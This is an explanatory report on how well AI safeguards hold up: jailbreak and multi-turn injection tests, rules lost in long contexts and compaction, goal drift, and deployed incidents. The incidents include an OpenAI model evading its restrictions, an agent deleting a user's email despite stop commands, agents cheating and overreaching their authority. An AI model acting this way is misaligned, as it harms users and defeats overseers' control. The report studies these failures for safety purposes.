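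Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show that results can depend heavily on the attacker. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI ran about 1,500 attacks, built mostly from publicly available jailbreaks, on four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 withstood all of them. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works for many forbidden requests) for either model below an estimated cost of $14,000. The other two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could each be jailbroken for under $300.

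If none of 1,500 attempts succeeds, the rule of three suggests that fewer than about 0.2% of attacks from the same source would work. But FAR.AI deliberately left out attacks that adapt to refusals. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, the test was meant as a minimum standard for any released model.

Attackers who adapted got further. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of pre-release testing, often within hours. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, also describes a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's result is good evidence that someone with public tools and little patience would struggle to misuse the model, but weak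 evidence about whether a specialist would.

Much longer red-teaming has the same limitation. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters around its models, allowed only one fully successful attack in more than 3,700 hours of human red-teaming. In February 2026, UK AISI announced that a fully automated attack had defeated them.

Even without a new method, the assurance from 3,700 hours of testing may not last long. Suppose a service has 100 million users and one in 100,000 spends an hour a week trying to get past its safeguards. Those 1,000 users would match the testers' total in less than four weeks, although most would be less skilled than the testers. Once one user finds a universal jailbreak and shares it, the others no longer need to search. The hazard for each further attempt can then jump from almost zero to almost one until the developer blocks that jailbreak.

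### How much expert effort safeguards withstand

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The report also compares two leading models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards with a publicly known jailbreak, and more than 7 hours to defeat the second's, which required a new one.

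This progress applies to one kind of harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of UK AISI's red team described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse, where developers had put most of their effort, and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public red-teaming competition, general capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. UK AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into them.

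In 2026, experts still needed only hours to get past cybersecurity safeguards. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July after what it called its most intensive safeguard testing, but UK AISI's jailbreaks still often took only hours.

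These times are probably shorter than a criminal would need. UK AISI's testers could read the reasoning of the model that checks for forbidden answers, knew the exact wording of the policy, and saw immediately how the filters had labelled each attempt. On the other hand, UK AISI has a small team, and anyone can attack a released model for as long as it stays available.

Hours of computing are even harder to compare with hours of expert work. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, the equivalent of running one A100 chip for 80 years. The best one it found let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test despite the safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that figure fell to zero. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the system for more than a month. UK AISI still found a universal jailbreak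 despite both efforts, so 700,000 hours of automated search cannot replace even a few days of work by the right people.

There is less evidence on how long repairs last. OpenAI changed GPT-5.6's safeguards in response to UK AISI's findings, and UK AISI found universal jailbreaks again in the next round, so a set of repairs often withstood only hours of further work by these testers. Before launch, OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported, but UK AISI expected more testing to find similar ones.

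Sometimes nobody outside the company confirms that a fix worked. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version.

A developer can at least keep old jailbreaks from working again. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes re-running jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on the new model, along with new rounds of automated red-teaming. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests still got past the model, which is why OpenAI puts further filters around it. Re-running old attacks extends the guarantee to new versions of the model, but only for attacks that someone has already found.

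### Attacks that take several turns

Most of the figures so far count each query as one attempt, but an attacker can also spread an attack over a whole session. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared single-message prompt injections with ones spread over up to five turns. The table shows how often each kind succeeded against agents running on six models.

| Model behind the agent | Rise in percentage points | Single message | Up to five turns |
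|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 36.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.4 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4o | 17.4 | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Qwen-3 | 11.2 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Gemini-3 | 2.1 | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| Claude 4.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The relative change is largest for GPT-5.1. A firm that had tested it only with single messages would have thought it nearly immune and underestimated its risk from longer attacks by a factor of ten. For GPT-4o and Qwen-3, Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of turns. Attacks succeeded more often with each increase until the rate levelled off, and extra turns helped more than extra rounds of refining the attack.

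The longer attacks differed from the single message in more than length. The single message was a fixed attack from 2024, while the longer attacks used a team of language models that adapted to what the agent did, so some of the difference in results may come from better attackers. This hardly matters to a firm, since real attackers can use both better methods and more turns, but it means the table cannot be used to predict results at ten or fifty turns.

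Counting turns as separate attempts does not reproduce the measured success rates either. If each of five independent attempts had a 2.1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 10% of the time, half the rate Jiang and colleagues found for GPT-5.1. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 99%, well above the 79.9% they found.

The zeros for Claude 4.5 are encouraging but limited. The percentages in the table are consistent with 144 test cases, and even with no successes in 144 cases, the true success rate could be as high as about 2%. The zeros also apply to only one type of attack. When the attacker was the agent's own user and had up to 20 turns, the success rate against Claude 4.5 was 73.3%. Adding a safety reminder to the agent's instructions reduced that only to 57.9%, although the same reminder cut the success rate of a third type of attack from 27.2% to 6.9%.

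## Experiments on long contexts and long sessions

An agent may also break rules late in a session even if nobody is attacking it. The firm tested its office agent in one-hour episodes that each began with an empty memory, but some employees leave it running for days. The agent would then have to keep behaving as well as it did in the first hour through hundreds of thousands of tokens of emails, tool output and conversation.

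A safety guarantee may not last through a long session for several reasons. A long context may worsen a model's behaviour whatever the context contains. A rule may be so far back that the model doesn't apply it to the current request. Compaction may delete the rule. The agent may copy its own earlier lapses, or another agent's. Or the agent may not change at all, and a longer session may simply contain more opportunities to fail. The right remedy depends on the cause. Ending sessions early would help if length is the cause, but if the risk of failure is the same in every hour, splitting one long session into ten short ones leaves the total risk unchanged.

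### Refusals at 200,000 tokens

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length most directly in *When Refusals Fail*. They gave agents harmful and harmless tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for tool-using agents, and compared results on the same tasks with and without filler of up to 200,000 tokens.

With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Hadeliya and colleagues report in their abstract that Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10%, but write in their results that it only halved. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often at first, then much more often as the filler approached the limit of its context window. GPT-5's refusal rate was very high and did not fall as the context grew longer.

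It is hard to tell whether these changes made the models safer or less safe. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so fewer refusals did not mean that it completed more harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its extra refusals. The model refused less often with 800,000 tokens of filler than with 200,000. Short tests would not have predicted any of these results, including whether refusals would rise or fall.

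The type and position of the filler also mattered, not just the amount. On harmful tasks, GPT-4.1-nano did better with passages of fiction than with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast deteriorated more slowly when the filler came before the task, which kept the instructions close to the point where the agent acted.

The main weakness is the filler, since no office session has 200,000 random tokens between a request and the response. The study also used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, and tested only four models.

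### Rules that fade and rules that hold

Developers train models to refuse requests for help with fraud, but most of a firm's own rules reach an agent only as text in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested how well such rules last. Each of 12 models worked through a scripted conversation about a software fault. At turn 2, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked whether the report followed the rules.

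Gamage recorded four models' compliance with each rule. The table gives some of the results as percentages, each based on about 30 conversations.

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
| Mistral Large 3: include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
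| Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5: end with an audit marker | 47 | 23 | 40 | 40 | 43 | 33 |
| Nemotron 120B: no bullet points | 77 | 43 | 43 | 60 | 50 | 63 |
| Gemma 4 31B: no bullet points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less reliably as a conversation goes on but keep following requirements. Mistral's results for bullet points and the incident number fit that conclusion well, but the other results are mixed. Mistral followed its three other prohibitions in at least 87% of reports at every turn. Qwen left out the required audit marker more often than not, and Gemma broke no rules in these conversations. The share of conversations with at least one broken rule rose between turns 5 and 25 for seven of the 12 models, stayed the same for two and fell for three.

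Bullet points are also an obvious way to lay out an incident report, so the rule against them goes against a strong habit. Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested whether a rule such as "never reveal a password" would fade at the same rate.

In another version of the experiment, Gamage added 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens. Qwen then obeyed the rule against bullet points only 10% of the time at turn 5, compared with 60% without the extra text. Over the whole data set, the number of tokens predicted failures but the number of turns did not, which seems to favour length as the cause. The subject of the added text seems to matter too, because when Gamage gave two other models neutral tool descriptions that were at least as long, these reproduced only 38% of the effect in one model and none of it in the other. A model that has used bullet points once may also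 fail again because it copies its own earlier reply.

### A safety rule left behind in the conversation

SCARBench, the benchmark that Shen and colleagues built for their study of forgotten safety rules, separates the length of the history from the position of the rule. Its rules also matter more than a rule about bullet points. In one of its 103 scenarios, a user asks an agent to back up a data file and then delete it. The conversation moves on to unrelated topics, including writers from Kyoto, the Japanese writing system and Bauhaus architecture. The user then asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file. An agent that deletes it without first making a backup has completed the task unsafely.

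Shen and colleagues ran every scenario in four versions, with or without the long conversation before the final request, and with or without a reminder of the rule in that request. The long conversations contained about 6,000 tokens. They ran each of seven models five times on each version. The table shows how often the models completed the task unsafely.

| Model | Short history, rule restated | Short history, rule not restated | Long history, rule restated | Long history, rule not restated |
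|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.5 had trouble only when the history was long and the user did not restate the rule. Length alone cannot explain this, because the model coped with long histories when the user restated the rule. Compaction cannot explain it either, because the rule was still in the context, word for word. In 11.5% of all pairs of runs, GPT-5.5 completed a task safely with the rule restated and unsafely without the reminder, so it was able to do those tasks safely.

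Results from the smaller models show that one explanation need not fit every system. Llama-3.1-8B completed 17.5% of tasks unsafely after a long history even when the rule was in the latest message, so length seems to affect it directly. Qwen-3.6's unsafe rate rose modestly, from 5.8% with short histories to 9.5% with long ones.

The long conversation puts more text between the rule and the request and also changes the subject, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. A request that names the file but doesn't mention the backup might also look more like a new instruction after dozens of messages about architecture than it would right after the rule.

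### Putting the rule back

Shen and colleagues designed their checker, STAR-Guard, to recover the overlooked rule. It has a restoration layer and an audit layer. In the restoration layer, a language model reads every user message as it arrives and looks for safety rules that should last beyond the current turn. The software stores what each rule covers, what triggers it and what it requires. When the user later starts or resumes a task, a language model selects the stored rules that apply, and the software adds them to the request.

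The audit layer is an ordinary program that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that an active rule forbids. If the agent has skipped a step that the rule requires first, such as a backup, the program carries out that step, confirms that it worked and then checks the original action again.

With STAR-Guard, GPT-5.5's unsafe completions after a long history fell from 12.4% to zero. Its safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%, so the improvement didn't come from blocking work. By the rule of three, no failures in 515 runs would put the true rate below about 0.6%. But those runs were five repetitions of each of 103 scenarios, and if repetitions nearly always turn out the same way, the limit is closer to 3%.

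GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6 had no unsafe completions either. The rate was 0.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.2% for Qwen-3.6, 1.9% for Qwen3.5-4B and 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, which completed only 10.7% of the tasks safely. On Qwen3.5-4B, restoration alone reduced unsafe completions from 31.1% to 4.3%, and the audit alone reduced them to 2.1%. A general reminder to follow all earlier requirements reduced them only to 28.0%.

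SCARBench suits this defence unusually well because all its rules have the form "do this before that", which a program can check exactly. The audit layer would have nothing definite to look for if a rule were "don't send anything that would embarrass the client".

### What a summary leaves out

Shen and colleagues also replaced the conversation with a summary written for the resumed task, and unsafe completions by Qwen3.5-4B rose from 31.1% to 35.3%. Compaction similarly replaces earlier conversation with a summary whenever a session outgrows the context window, but the model writes that summary without seeing the user's next request.

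*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect of a single compaction. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, read a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and were later asked to do something that would break it. They never broke the rule while the full history was in context, but they broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. Models that were never given the rule took the prohibited action in 47% of runs.

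Chen then separated the effect of deleting the rule from the effect of context length. GLM-5.1 never broke the rules with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. A summary that left the rule out led to violations in 60% of runs, and putting the rule back into the same summary eliminated them. The violation rate also depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

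Violations rose the most for rules specific to one company, such as a $100 spending limit. They increased by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not reading someone's private keys. Rules in the system message, a block of instructions that the software preserved during compaction, lost none of their effect. The study's main weakness is that Chen required very short summaries. Violations fell from 28% to 7% when the limit was raised from 15 words to 300.

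In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b with contexts of about 100,000 tokens. They asked it to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Such messages came only after compaction, so they may account for some of the deletions.

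Restating the rule immediately after compaction reduced the figure from 30 sessions to 13. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. Restating the rule may not be enough when the summary misstates the task.

In wider tests, Wang and colleagues inserted rules into the context and found that the compacted text kept only 17% of the rules on average. In one setting, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell steadily as contexts grew to 100,000 tokens, while the summaries stayed about the same length. Longer contexts can therefore cause harm through compaction even when the model handles long contexts well.

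*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a 2026 review of how agent software manages context, suggests that rewriting the context loses rules but merely shortening it does not. The evidence for this is weak. The shortening method it cites replaced old tool outputs with placeholders, and the comparison measured how many coding problems the agent solved, not whether rules were kept. Shortening can also lose a rule if it deletes the text containing it. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five most recent turns, without rewriting them, almost none of the rules they had inserted at the start were preserved.

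Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied much longer and more realistic work. Their agents had six to ten hours to rebuild a piece of software, reproduce a research paper or train a small model. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly depended on how often they compacted, since both could re-read their own files. But the software task had three rules against cheating that existed only in the conversation. On average, 0.9 of these rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth. Part of that increase may arise because models that compact more often supply more of the later summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7.

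In this study, agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so losing the rules cannot have started the cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could instead cause the loss, because an agent that is already cheating has little reason to repeat the rules in its summary. Their experiment therefore shows that agents lose rules in long runs, but not that the loss made these agents behave worse.

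They also examined 44 real coding sessions and found that summaries kept 81% of users' instructions, compared with the 17% that Wang and colleagues found. Many of the real instructions described the product, and the summaries kept 94% of those, whereas Wang and colleagues had inserted rules unrelated to the surrounding work. The gap is smaller but still wide for similar kinds of instruction, since summaries of the real sessions kept 63% of instructions about what the agent should leave alone.

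Compaction is the best-established of the possible causes, and it can be partly remedied with little overhead. Chen copied the rules back into the context after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens, and saw no violations in the main experiment. Wang and colleagues used a separate model to collect the rules and kept over 90% of them. The office firm could do the same, or put its permanent rules in the system message, but it would still need some way to recognise rules that employees invent during a session.

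### Goal drift and bad precedents

An agent can remember its instructions and still gradually move away from them, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) placed agents in a simulated stock market with a goal such as maximising profit, while other messages pressed them to pursue a different one. All the tested agents drifted to some extent. The researchers found signs that agents become more likely to copy earlier patterns as the context gets longer.

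In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted during 30 steps under pressure, but GPT-4o-mini, an older model included for comparison, did. This is good evidence that a few dozen steps do not inevitably cause drift, and that a finding about one generation of models may not apply to the next.

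The same models did much worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal. The instructions hadn't changed, so the likely cause is the earlier drift in the history. Similarly, when Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into the record of a counting task, models made more mistakes afterwards.

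Menon and colleagues also ran a version in which the agent first had to reduce emissions and then switch to maximising profit. GPT-4o-mini played the emissions phase and the first ten steps after the switch before a newer model took over. With a 32-step emissions phase, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps. With 16 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash also recovered when it reasoned before answering. A longer history made recovery harder, but it also contained more bad examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether the length or the examples mattered.

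Some of this drift came from a failure to reverse earlier purchases. In the 32-step version, most models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought, although their instructions covered existing holdings. An office agent could likewise continue a half-finished project without correcting an earlier mistake. The main weakness of the experiments is that the bad history came from a single run of a weaker model, so they show that models can copy bad precedents but not how often they set such precedents themselves.

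### Failures that need no decay

Some failures happen early in a session. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's authority. In one task, for example, the agent could draft an email from the contact record it had, or search a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. No attacker was involved. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs, mostly by collecting data they didn't need early in the run. Fewer violations came later, when agents widened the task or kept working after it should have ended.

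Shorter sessions would do little to prevent the early violations, since a rule that the agent ignores at the start has not lost its influence over time. These rates don't apply to everyday work, because Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt the agent. When people checked 20 of the tasks, they judged the permitted route workable in only 70%. Still, the study gives reason not to attribute every failure in a long run to its length.

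A constant risk of failure can also look like decay. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* measured how the success of nine models fell as tasks grew longer. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a curve based on a fixed chance of failure per step fit best. In the other eight, performance held up until a critical length and then dropped, so a test that stopped short of that length would have missed the drop. These figures measure task completion, not safety, but the same arithmetic applies. GPT-5.5's rate of unsafe completions was 1.0% with the rule restated. If the risk were the same each time, the chance of at least one unsafe completion in 100 such tasks would be 63%, even without decay.

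*EUDAIMONIA*, a 2026 study of undesirable behaviour in chatbots, cites a finding by Laban and colleagues that performance falls by 39% on average when users spread a task's instructions over several turns. A model can therefore do worse in a conversation that is far from filling its context window. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports a decline in safe responses when users kept pursuing the same harmful aim, but pressure increased along with the number of turns.

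In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested whether repeated reminders help. They ran 12-turn conversations with simulated users who held unsupported beliefs. Assistants that received regular reminders endorsed the beliefs less than assistants that received none, by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4. But the study detected no difference between regular reminders and a single safety instruction. If the single instruction had worn off quickly, the regular reminders should have done better. With only nine simulated users, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

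### From padded contexts to work that lasts days

Artificial padding lets researchers change the length of a history while keeping the task, the rule and the final request the same, which allowed SCARBench to isolate the effect of not restating a rule. A bad result is also informative at any length. If an agent overlooks a rule after 6,000 tokens of harmless conversation, a firm has no reason to trust it with the same rule after three days.

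The firm can conclude much less from a good result. For a model with a million-token context window, 6,000 tokens is under 1% of the available space. Padding, even 200,000 tokens of it, also leaves out most of what happens during long work. The agent makes no decisions in the padding, so it can't create bad precedents or leave mistakes in files. No user changes an instruction halfway through, and there are few opportunities to cause harm. The runs of six to ten hours that Salle and colleagues studied come closer to real work, but the goals were fixed and no user intervened.

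For long tasks, researchers have proposed splitting the objective into smaller ones and training agents to check periodically whether they are still on course. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures and safeguards, found no benchmark in the literature it cites that measures whether either method preserves an objective over hours or days. The newest OpenAI model in any of the experiments is GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The results for goal drift suggest that newer models could do considerably better, but they could also fail in ways that these tests don't cover.

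The firm could learn more by applying SCARBench's comparison to its own sessions. It would let the agent do real work for three days, with compaction switched on, and then make two copies of the whole session, including the memory and files. A tester would make the same risky request in both copies but restate the relevant rule in only one. Another agent would receive the request and the rule in a fresh session. Differences between the three would show whether the long session had changed the agent's behaviour and whether a reminder was enough to correct it. But each trial takes three days of work to prepare. Even if the agent behaved safely without a reminder in 100 separate sessions, the firm could conclude only that it fails less than about 3% of the time on that kind of request on the third day.

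## Reports from deployed systems

People already run AI systems for hours or days on work that no tester designed, and some users report what goes wrong. Their reports can reveal failures that experiments miss. But nobody controls the conditions, so it is often unclear whether a failure happened because the session was long or would have happened in a short one too.

### A long-running model that OpenAI paused

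OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a general-purpose model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI announced around May 2026 that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During the internal use, the model acted outside its restrictions more than once, in one case after about an hour of trying. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not revealed this behaviour.

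Earlier models usually stopped when they hit a restriction, while this one often kept going. A half-hour test would have missed the incident that took an hour, and a longer test of an earlier model would probably have missed it too. Persistence alone could explain that incident, but the length of the run may also have contributed, since OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs.

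OpenAI paused access and used the incidents to write new evaluations, reasoning that a test should match real use in both the kind of work and its length. It found that improving the model's results on these evaluations made the model safer in real use. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, after which the model stayed aligned for longer.

OpenAI also introduced a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory, meaning everything the model has done so far in the session. Many existing controls check one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones, so they can miss a forbidden result that an agent reaches through permitted steps, as with the office agent's shared folder. If the model seems to be getting around a restriction, the new monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

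To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI reported that everything they missed was low-severity. This is encouraging but weak evidence. OpenAI did not publish the number of replays or the share of misbehaviour caught, and the model might not repeat its original behaviour in a replay. The test also covered only failures OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI was assessing its own system, and its severity ratings involved some judgement. One of the misses it rated low-severity was a disruptive command that did no damage only because it timed out.

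OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. If that period was five weeks, and the prior probability that the repaired system is flawless is 50%, Bishop and colleagues' method would give 95% confidence in only one more week without a serious failure at the same level of use. This assumes that the monitor would notice a serious failure.

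The safeguards also protect only the sessions where they are switched on. A day after publishing its account, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had deliberately left these safeguards off for that evaluation.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should begin with limited use, watch closely and be ready to stop. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, welcomes the pause but warns that a developer who keeps patching one problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb". The warning is reasonable, since repairs tend to leave rarer faults in place. But some of OpenAI's changes were broader than patches. Better memory for instructions and a monitor that looks at whole trajectories could help with failures nobody has seen yet.

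Some mistakes can't be reversed even when a model's use is limited. In one incident, OpenAI quickly withdrew material that a model had published, but outsiders had already seen it and used it in their own work.

### An agent that deleted a researcher's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to go through her email. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue wrote that she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so. It began deleting emails anyway. Screenshots show her telling it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but it kept going. She had to run to the computer hosting the agent to shut it down.

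Yue blamed compaction. The agent had behaved well for weeks when she used it in the same way on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" in the process. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* points out that she had given the instruction in the main chat, which compaction summarises. Her explanation also fits the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which an agent deleted emails without permission only after compaction.

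Yue's explanation is still an inference. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suspected a standing instruction to be proactive was the cause. Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find, but might have missed something and had not yet worked that part out. Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* reports that Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, and it replied that it did and had violated it. This is poor evidence against her explanation, because her question had just reminded the agent of the instruction, and language models often agree with whatever a question implies. The summary the agent was working from would be much better evidence.

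If Yue is right, the failure depended on the amount of text. A large mailbox can fill a context window within a single request, so the session could have been short in both minutes and turns. A firm that limited its office agent to one-hour sessions could still see the same failure.

The ignored stop messages look like a separate fault. A version of OpenClaw released just after the incident added two phrases Yue had sent, "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", to those that halt the agent (OpenClaw, 2026). This suggests that earlier versions did not treat them as stop commands. If so, the messages could have failed even in the first minute of a session with an empty inbox.

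OpenClaw now does more to preserve requests during compaction. According to its documentation page *Compaction*, as of November 2026, the software keeps a copy of the user's current request, up to a certain length, through repeated compactions. This would probably have preserved Yue's instruction. However, when the important facts don't fit into the summary, the software uses a method described there as "deliberately lossy", which may drop older details and pending requests, and it shows the user a warning. If the summary takes too long to write, the software can instead remove older messages without summarising them, and no notice appears in the chat.

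### ChatGPT's safeguards in long conversations

Unlike Yue's instruction, which existed only in the conversation, safety behaviour that a developer trains into the model cannot be deleted by compaction, but it can still become less reliable. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a crisis hotline when they first mention suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards.

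The statement mentioned recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. Edwards (2025), in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, an article for Ars Technica, reports that OpenAI published the statement after news of a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT. OpenAI's statement is general and does not establish that weakening safeguards explain what happened in this case. Extensive use also gives a chatbot more occasions to respond badly, even if its safeguards do not weaken.

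OpenAI then announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, reports that ChatGPT had also begun reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. OpenAI had also built a test from long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures, and it estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in them.

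OpenAI warns that its tests contain unusually hard cases, so the failure rate of up to 5% does not represent ordinary traffic. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a failure, since clinicians who rated the model's responses in related tests agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Even a low failure rate matters at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If each had one such conversation a week and ChatGPT failed in 1% of them, it would fail about 15 people per million users every week.

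OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported further improvements in internal tests of long conversations, with safe responses up 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and 16% in cases of harm to others. A model that already scores above 95% can't improve by 50%, so the May figures must come from a different test or scoring method. They show progress on the new measure, but not how much the safeguards had improved since October.

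The May tests also concerned a somewhat different problem, in which signs of danger emerge gradually. A request may look harmless until someone reads it alongside what the user wrote an hour earlier. A short session is no safer here, because a model that saw only the last message would probably miss the danger. The model needs the information in the long history, but getting the model to use it is difficult.

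Because earlier warning signs are sometimes in another chat, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time about signs of serious risk. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. They are less likely than a full history to overload the model, but they could carry a mistake from one conversation into the next.

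### Microsoft's limit of five turns

A developer can also limit sessions to the lengths its evidence covers. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's post about the first week, *The new Bing & Edge*, reports that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into responses outside its intended tone. Microsoft thought very long sessions could confuse the model.

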